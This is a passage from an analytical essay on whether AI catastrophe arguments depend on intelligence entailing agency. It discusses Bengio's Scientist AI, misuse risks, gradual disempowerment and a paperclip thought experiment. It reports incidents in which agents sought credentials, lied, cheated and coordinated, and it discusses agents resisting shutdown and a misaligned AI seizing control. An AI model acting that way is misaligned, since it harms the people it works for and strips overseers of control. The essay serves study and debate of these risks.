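Defenders can answer that the agents didn't need a lasting goal to do real damage. Of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. That looks like small-scale instrumental convergence, though the agents were only trying to pass. Bostrom's argument requires a goal that extends some way into the future, and a long enough assignment can supply one.

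This is a good reply, and it means the distinction between a task and a final goal is less reassuring for longer tasks. Like the system with six months to raise profits, an agent with five years to dominate a market would benefit from extra resources and have a reason to keep anyone from cancelling the project. Even if the agent lost all interest on the last day, it would have had five years to resist people who wanted to stop it.

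Whether it *would* resist still depends on how it treats their instructions. The incidents give us reason to doubt that today's agents reliably treat limits as part of the task, especially when the agents can't succeed within those limits. We would learn more from testing whether agents accept an unwelcome order to stop partway through a long and valuable project than from another increase in time horizons.

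## Whether the economic reply concedes the conceptual point

Soares tries to show that long tasks require agency. Defenders who rely on competition don't need his argument, because they predict that companies will build agents on purpose. But if agency came automatically with intelligence, companies wouldn't have to build it on purpose. So a critic can say that these defenders have given up the disputed claim that a very intelligent system is bound to be an agent.

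### Three claims about intelligence and agency

People often run three claims together:

- Entailment: any sufficiently intelligent system is an agent.
- By-product: the usual ways of building intelligent systems also produce agents, whether or not anyone wants them.
- Choice: people will build agents on purpose.

The entailment claim is false if a system could be extremely intelligent without being an agent, even if nobody ever builds one. To test the by-product claim, researchers have to look at what training does, and a few exceptions wouldn't refute it. The choice claim is a forecast about what companies and governments will do. It could be true even if training never produced a goal by accident, and it could be false even if agents were easy to build.

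The economic reply supports only the choice claim. Gwern compares a tool with an agent that can do the same work, and argues that the agent will earn more because nobody has to approve its steps. In making this comparison, Gwern accepts that a system can be intelligent without being an agent, since otherwise there would be no such tool. Gwern also argues that systems learn faster when they choose their own data, but that makes agency a way to become intelligent, not part of the definition of intelligence.

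The critics are right that the economic reply concedes the conceptual point. Defenders can answer that their argument never needed the conceptual point. The definition of nuclear fission doesn't imply that anyone will build a bomb, but people who worried about bombs in 1939 only had to predict that some government would. Carlsmith's premise about strong incentives, to which he gave a probability of 80%, is likewise a prediction and doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined.

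The economic reply is a good answer for anyone who argues as Carlsmith does. It doesn't help a defender who says that a superhuman translator without aims can't be intelligent, because evidence about what companies buy can't show that intelligence entails having aims.

### What changes once defenders grant the point

We can no longer infer that an AI is dangerous just because it passes a capability threshold. Suppose two companies have copies of the same superhuman model. One sells its copy's answers to chemistry questions, while the other gives its copy a bank account and tells it to raise profits for five years. Both copies get the same test scores, but only the second has a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

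Capability still matters a great deal for agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that as agents become more capable, people are more likely to lose control of them, and that losing control would do more harm.

The conclusion also becomes as uncertain as the social forecast it depends on:

risk = P(agents) × P(catastrophe if agents) + P(no agents) × P(catastrophe if no agents)

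Here "agents" means very capable agents with long-range goals. If we leave out the second half, MIRI's figure of more than 90% requires a more than 90% chance that somebody builds such agents, even if they are certain to be fatal. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone builds them, and a 95% chance that they would be fatal if built, gets 57%. MIRI's own estimate allows for this kind of uncertainty, since it applies only if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

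Forecasts of people's behavior can also change it. Executives who are convinced that their rivals will build agents have a reason to build them first, and governments convinced that companies will build them have a reason to intervene.

For ordinary agents, though, the forecast has already come true. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, written in September 2026 about this year's incidents, explains the behaviour of agents that companies had already built. The remaining uncertainty is whether people will build much more capable agents and give them long-range goals, so the concession may lower a defender's estimate only a little.

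If intelligence doesn't entail agency, the biggest change is that people can reduce the danger by limiting an AI's agency. Otherwise, they could only keep AI from becoming too intelligent or try to give it good goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest narrowing what a system knows, restricting the actions it can take, letting it plan only a short way ahead, and having a trustworthy AI check its actions. Designers, companies and lawmakers can each impose some of these limits.

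### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues accept most of what the argument for catastrophe says about agents. They accept instrumental convergence and think competition favours more agentic systems. But they deny that AI has to be an agent to be highly intelligent. They divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome can be very intelligent but, in their example, has no affordances.
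- Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome in the environment to another, other things being equal.

They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. This seems right for goal-directedness, since a system with no preference about outcomes has no reason to seek power. It is less convincing for affordances because, as they point out, an AI shut inside a sealed computer can still affect the world through the people who talk to it. If it had goals, it could choose its answers to get itself released. Any AI useful enough to consult has some affordances, which may be why they propose to limit both goal-directedness and affordances.

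Their design, called Scientist AI, has one part that proposes theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. It also separates "someone claimed this" from "this is true". Suppose the system starts with a 10% probability that a supplement cures colds. It then reads a glowing review, which it thinks it would see with 80% probability if the supplement worked and 60% if it didn't, because sellers pay for praise. The probability that it works becomes

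(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13%

An AI trained to imitate people might learn to write such reviews, but Scientist AI would treat them only as weak evidence. Its starting assumptions and data determine the right answer, so it can't choose another answer to influence readers. A real neural network would only approximate this calculation, so Bengio and colleagues also have to consider what effects its errors might have.

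The training method is meant to keep those errors from serving a goal. A prediction that a bank will fail, for example, could cause the failure if customers read it and withdraw their money. If developers rewarded predictions that came true after publication, they could end up with a system that favours self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore require developers to train on fixed data and never to select a system for the effects of its answers, a condition they call consequence invariance. Companies could find this hard to maintain, because they would normally drop a version whose answers drove customers away.

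### What LawZero has shown and built

Bengio and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that, under certain assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most R × C. They group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply any group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

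In practice, nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severely harming 100 users might require 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

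They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors often have a common cause. If 1% of predictors wrongly treated a certain kind of flattery as harmless, and that error was enough to produce all 10,000 approvals, the share would be 1%. Their argument is also a counting argument, like Carlsmith's about schemers but with a reassuring conclusion, so it is only as good as its account of how training picks a system. C is supposed to cover that, and they argue that C is small but haven't measured it.

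Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the proof as a formal argument that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. One experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether ordinary language models detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, so it doesn't show whether a Scientist AI would stay free of goals.

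In September 2026 Canada and Germany gave the project 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI. So far, Scientist AI is a detailed proposal, which may be enough to cast doubt on entailment but doesn't show that such a system would work well enough for companies to prefer it to an agent.

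### Turning a predictor into an agent

The best-known objection to designs like this is that anyone can turn them into agents, and Bengio and colleagues raise it themselves. A user could write a short program that does the following:

1. Ask the predictor which available action is most likely to raise a company's profits.
2. Carry out that action.
3. Give the predictor the results and ask again.

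The predictor still only estimates probabilities, but together with the program it makes up an agent, like Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

This shows that a non-agentic system may not stay that way for long, which supports the choice claim, but it doesn't show that the predictor was an agent all along.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a system's agency should be in separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor checking each action for harm. An auditor can read and change that code, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in a neural network. But a goal such as "raise profits for five years" gives an agent the same reasons to gain resources whether it is written in plain text or hidden in a network.

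The check for harm could help if whoever runs the program leaves it in place and it covers the whole series of actions. Suppose it allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each just under the limit, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster, if the risks are independent. Bengio and colleagues recognize that small risks can add up and say that a real system would also need an overall limit. Their proof doesn't cover agents built on the predictor.

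They also discuss the worry that agents will outcompete a non-agentic system. They again propose putting agency in the surrounding code, so that the complete system can search for information and use tools. LawZero, which was founded to build AI without goals of its own, says it is already researching agentic extensions. So even LawZero sees a use for agents, much as we would expect if the economic reply is right.

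### Whether one safe design is enough

In his January 2026 essay *The Resource Frame*, Drexler says that the burden of proof is asymmetric. He argues that his opponents have to show that dangerous autonomous agency emerges in *all* sufficiently capable AI, while he only has to show that capable systems stay bounded and steerable under some designs and paths of development. He writes, "Showing that some architectures avoid the problem is sufficient."

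He is right about entailment, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. A safe design is useful, but it does little to refute the claim that agency arises as a by-product, because the usual methods could still produce agents.

His argument fails against the choice claim. A defender of that claim says only that somebody will build a dangerous agent and nobody will stop it, not that all capable AI will be dangerous. One safe design doesn't refute this, because other people can use other designs. Suppose 20 developers could each build a dangerous agent, and each independently has a 95% chance of sticking to a safe design. The chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

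Both sides still have a case to make, since people might contain the agent that the other developer builds. A defender has to argue that containment would fail, and Drexler has to argue that it would succeed or that nobody would build the agent. He says in *The Resource Frame* that safety requires deliberate design, and that governance is one way to deal with agency that arises from particular choices, so he isn't claiming that safe designs will spread by themselves.

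### What policy would have to do

A safe design can still affect those choices. Suppose a company would earn 100 million dollars a year from an unrestricted agent and 40 million from the best safe alternative. A law against the agent would cost the company 60 million a year. If a better safe system would earn 90 million, the law would cost only 10 million, and the company would have much less reason to lobby against it or break it. Bengio and colleagues hope for this effect internationally. They think only global coordination can end the race to build agents, and they expect countries to coordinate more easily if they can get many of the benefits of AI more safely.

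Companies would also have to adopt the safer system. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, one person at LawZero says the team would celebrate if other models became so safe that nobody bought its product. But companies might also turn down a guardrail because it blocks actions their customers pay for.

Limits on agency may be harder to enforce than limits on capability. Regulators can test a model before its release, but a customer can later turn it into an agent by running it in a loop on a private computer. To limit agency, regulators would have to check what developers reward in training, what access companies give their systems, and how long those systems run without review. If anyone can download the model, these checks will miss many of the agents that people build with it.

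Perhaps for this reason, Bengio doesn't think a safe design removes the need for restraint. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable AI. This is consistent with thinking that intelligence and agency are separate, because if a short program can turn a predictor into an agent, limiting the predictor's capability also limits how dangerous that agent can be.

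## Which catastrophic risks follow from capability alone

People can also do harm with AI that never becomes an agent. An arsonist already has a goal and only needs matches. So even if critics are right that arguments for catastrophe get agency from a definition, some of the danger may remain. To see how much, we can restate the case without the words "intelligence" and "goal":

1. AI systems will exist that can do certain dangerous things when somebody uses them, such as helping to make a virus, breaking into computers or doing AI research.
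2. Somebody will use them in a way that leads to catastrophe.

Strictly speaking, no catastrophe follows from the first premise alone, because a capability that nobody uses does no harm. The second premise needs different support for each kind of catastrophe, and the question is which kinds require assuming that an AI has goals of its own.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. In misuse, people deliberately do harm with AI, which may work exactly as its designers intended. Systemic risks come from the way whole societies use AI, and can arise without any single system behaving badly. Only misalignment requires an AI that pursues anything, because it happens when a system pursues something people didn't want.

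These risks also differ in how bad they could get. Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but people can eventually recover, and existential if humanity never recovers its full potential. In their October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki stress that extinction is much harder to argue for, because one must explain how the harm would spread, why nobody would stop it, and why scattered groups of survivors couldn't adapt. Evidence for one of these steps isn't evidence for the next. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate a probability of extinction.

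### Weapons and cyberattacks

For weapons misuse, the second premise is that some people want to cause mass harm and that AI would give them an ability they lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that is the best public test of whether AI gives beginners laboratory skills. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the ordinary internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

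The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

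So few people finished that one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. The AI group generally got further through the steps of each task. It also did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference could be chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

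The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The group with AI and the group without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have.

This is good evidence that high scores on biology tests don't translate directly into lab skills. It is weaker evidence about the current danger, because AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025. It is also limited evidence about trained biologists, who might benefit more or less from the same help. The trial didn't require participants to turn a virus into a weapon.

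Even modest help from AI could matter if many people tried to start a pandemic. Suppose 200 people try over a decade, each with a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.42, the total would rise to about 25%, and multiplying by 2.62 would raise it to about 41%. These figures are illustrative, but the result doesn't depend on what goals, if any, the AI has. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives to defenders, which Drexler expects to offset some of the harm.

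A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity is far from extinction. An AI agent that wanted everyone dead might search for people who had isolated themselves, which a virus can't do. Weapons misuse is therefore a strong example of how AI could lead to catastrophe without being an agent, but a weaker example of how it could lead to extinction.

Cyberattacks also need only human attackers and poor defences. This year's break-ins by AI agents show that current models can get into real organizations' systems, and a criminal could ask a model to use the same skill. Drexler gives the example of a system with full internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a price will fall and then crash a power grid to make it fall. That system would be an agent, but a person could have the same idea and use AI only to write the malicious code.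 Agents would let attackers reach more targets at once, so the danger is smaller without them. A damaged grid is also easier to recover from than the loss of a population, and Grey and Segerie list attacks that cripple a country's infrastructure as catastrophic, not existential.

### A small group that controls the AI

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a dilemma about AGI, which they define as AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. If AGI has the wrong goals, it may take control from humanity, but if it does what its operators want, they may use it to take control from everybody else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone could be trusted with that much power.

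They acknowledge that their arguments presuppose an AGI that pursues goals. If a reader objects, they would stipulate that AGI is a goal-directed agent and point out the strong incentives to build agents. But the second half of their dilemma requires much less agency from the AI than the first, because the ambition comes from its operators.

A would-be dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. If a coup needs 1,000 helpers and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, there is a 63% chance that someone will. If AI does most of their work and the coup needs only 20 helpers, the chance falls to 2%. AI that only writes plans and designs weapons would still leave most of those jobs to people. To replace the soldiers, the would-be dictator would need AI that acts as an agent while carrying out orders over long periods. But this AI needs no aims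 beyond its orders, and greater obedience would make it more useful to the dictator.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people can misuse AGI on this scale only if it is sufficiently aligned with them, since they couldn't carry out a plan with a system they couldn't control. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, although some approaches could in principle avoid this. Their argument makes Drexler's picture less reassuring, because if AI remains an obedient tool, it matters more who owns it, even though we have less reason to fear the AI itself.

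### A gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a way for people to lose control without any AI trying to take it. According to *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human participation. AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing human work. For example, a government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have less reason to invest in its people's health and education, even if everyone could still vote.

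*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional and involving many systems, not caused by any single agent. In the pathway it charts, capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Instead of AI agency, the argument assumes that organizations keep replacing people with AI because each organization gains by it, and that nobody reverses the overall result.

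The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that even the paths without power-seeking AI "still rely on AI being misaligned". If AI systems invested people's money well and warned them when their influence was slipping, people could live off their capital and would have time to react. The objection is reasonable, but people who live off capital are more exposed than people who work, because they depend entirely on the state to protect their investments and have no wage to fall back on if they lose them.

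Formal ownership also doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. But English kings lost their power through force as well as gradual change, as when Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of conflict. He argues that the feedback loops in these accounts only make things worse, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organizing against it. He borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through. He also expects some of the largest disruptions to come from people's reactions to the *prospect* of advanced AI, possibly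 before it arrives. His criticism makes a smooth slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but the struggle over AI could be destructive too.

Kulveit and colleagues also have to show that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI isn't enough to make it so, because people may keep both the right to take those decisions back and institutions able to do so. An AI without goals wouldn't resist when people tried to reclaim a decision, though a company that profited from the arrangement might. So the risk remains even if the AI isn't an agent, but it is weaker.

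### Faster AI research

Drexler accepts that automated research could make AI improve extremely fast without any self-improving agent. The only further premise is that developers automate the research and use the results. He thinks people have become complacent because they assume that rapid progress requires self-improving agents.

Fast research makes the other risks worse by leaving less time to prepare for them, though it isn't a catastrophe in itself. Drexler replies that people can set the objectives of research and monitor its products from outside, without slowing it down by taking part in every step. This seems right, but the monitoring has to speed up too. If research went 12 times as fast, a safety board that met every three months would have three years' worth of progress to review at each meeting.

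Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because safeguards may have started with plenty of margin. To tell whether it had, we would need to know how large that margin was, and they say there is no agreed way to measure either side of the gap.

### Takeover by the AI itself

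Of the conclusions on the list, only takeover by a misaligned system requires the AI to be an agent, because power is of no use to a system that has no stake in any outcome.

The system may not need to be a perfectly consistent agent, however. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider whether AGI will run on a collection of competing habits instead of one final goal. They answer that training keeps habits that are useful, and these may include dangerous ones such as seeking power. They also consider the objection that a specialized method will usually serve a goal better than power would. They reply that drinking water may matter most for staying alive, but people still look after their health in other ways. An AGI could likewise use the best method and also seek power. With these replies, the argument requires less coherence, but it still assumes a system whose behaviour serves some goal.

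The table below shows what each conclusion requires if we don't assume that AI has goals of its own. "Survives" means that the catastrophe described is still possible, not that it is likely or would cause extinction.

| Conclusion | Premise that replaces agency in the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | Some people want mass harm, AI helps them, and defences fail | Survives |
| Cyberattack | Attackers have access to capable AI, and defences fail | Survives |
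| Seizure of power by a small group | The group controls far better AI than anyone else, and it obeys them | Survives |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Institutions keep replacing people, and nobody can reverse it | Survives in weaker form |
| Rapid automated AI research | Developers automate research faster than safeguards can adapt | Survives in weaker form, by worsening other risks |
| Takeover by a misaligned system | None | Needs agency |

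### The risks Drexler accepts

Drexler would agree with much of this table. In section 14 of his 2019 report, on the dangers of AI services, he says that access to them could help bad actors in ways nobody has yet imagined. He also expects unintended harm, because a service to one person can threaten another person's job, privacy or security. Elsewhere in the report he warns that familiar problems such as failures, abuse and economic disruption may arrive sooner than people expect, and in more acute forms.

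His most interesting example is AI systems that are good at pleasing "the people they harm". Developers already use AI to make games more addictive and to choose appealing messages, true or not. Suppose a company tests two versions of a health adviser. The accurate version keeps 60% of its users for a month, and a more flattering one keeps 70%. The company releases the flattering version, makes new variants of it and repeats the test. After ten rounds, the company's selection may have produced an adviser that people love but that is bad for their health, even if no version ever chose an answer for its effect on users.

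Drexler compares this to news that spreads regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. He thinks the remedies raise political questions that may be intractable. The harm is far less severe than extinction, but it could contribute to a gradual loss of influence if people came to rely on advice that companies had selected for its appeal.

So Drexler's criticism shortens the list of risks without emptying it.

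### When the plan itself is dangerous

An AI that only gives advice, but does so extremely effectively, is harder to classify. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story about one. A developer has built a language model with superb intuition but no wants and no memory. It can do no more coherent thinking than a person could in about ten seconds. The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the developer wants a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt it for ideas, prompt it to write code for each idea, and run the code.

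The developer reads the program but doesn't run it. Had it run, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. But in one call, the model might have found that the programs were badly coordinated and produced code to coordinate them. Later calls could have built on that code until the programs together formed a powerful system for obtaining paperclips. The model wrote the program because it was a good answer, and needn't have wanted any of this.

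Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, which puts dangerous things within reach, and that an agent "merely actualizes this danger". Veedrac adds in the comments that being an agent doesn't make a dog dangerous.

Stronger search could be more dangerous even if nothing is trying to do harm. Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans for getting paperclips, and the one that yields the most would also kill many people. A planner that scores plans only by paperclips has a 0.1% chance of finding that plan if it checks ten at random, but will always recommend it after comparing all 10,000.

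This assumes that the most effective plan is dangerous, and readers of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* disputed that. One said that the most precise possible measurement of a piece of wood is a harmless number on paper. Veedrac answered that a measurement is safe because it leaves so little room for anything else, whereas a baseball optimized hard enough for speed would end the world. Another reader argued that people can live only within a narrow range of conditions, such as oxygen levels, so pushing the world very hard in almost any direction is likely to take it outside that range.

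That seems plausible for a request with no limits, but much less so for one with a budget and a deadline. Developers can also score plans by their side effects. Drexler suggests rejecting options that models predict people would disapprove of. But he concedes that an adviser with no incentive to manipulate anyone could still propose something that meets the request in a perverse way. Avoiding this depends on how well the system assesses its options.

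One objection is that searching for plans this effectively is already agency. One commenter argued that agency is clearly not independent of optimization power, because carrying out a plan requires continued thought. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does produce its steps one at a time, as needed, and that being able to think of a good next action is different from being an agent that takes it.

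Strong search for plans is a capability. The model selects a plan for the effects it would have *if somebody carried it out*, so it does much of the thinking an agent would do, but it doesn't choose its answer for the effect of giving that answer. If it did, it would have presented the program in whatever way made the developer most likely to run it, and Veedrac accepts that refusing would then have been much harder.

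In the paperclip story, running the program would create an agent, and Veedrac agrees that the resulting structure could count as one. So the story mainly supports the prediction that people will turn tools into agents, as they could with Scientist AI. Another of Veedrac's examples requires no AI agent. People building a paperclip factory ask only for advice, and with the model's help they invent self-replicating machines that would kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions. Instead of agency, this example relies on the premise that people will build something very dangerous and fail to keep it safe, which is close to the premise behind weapons misuse.

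In both examples, a person could still stop the disaster by refusing to carry out the plan. One reader of the post predicted that someone would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button. Today's coding agents run code that a model has just written, often before anyone has read it.
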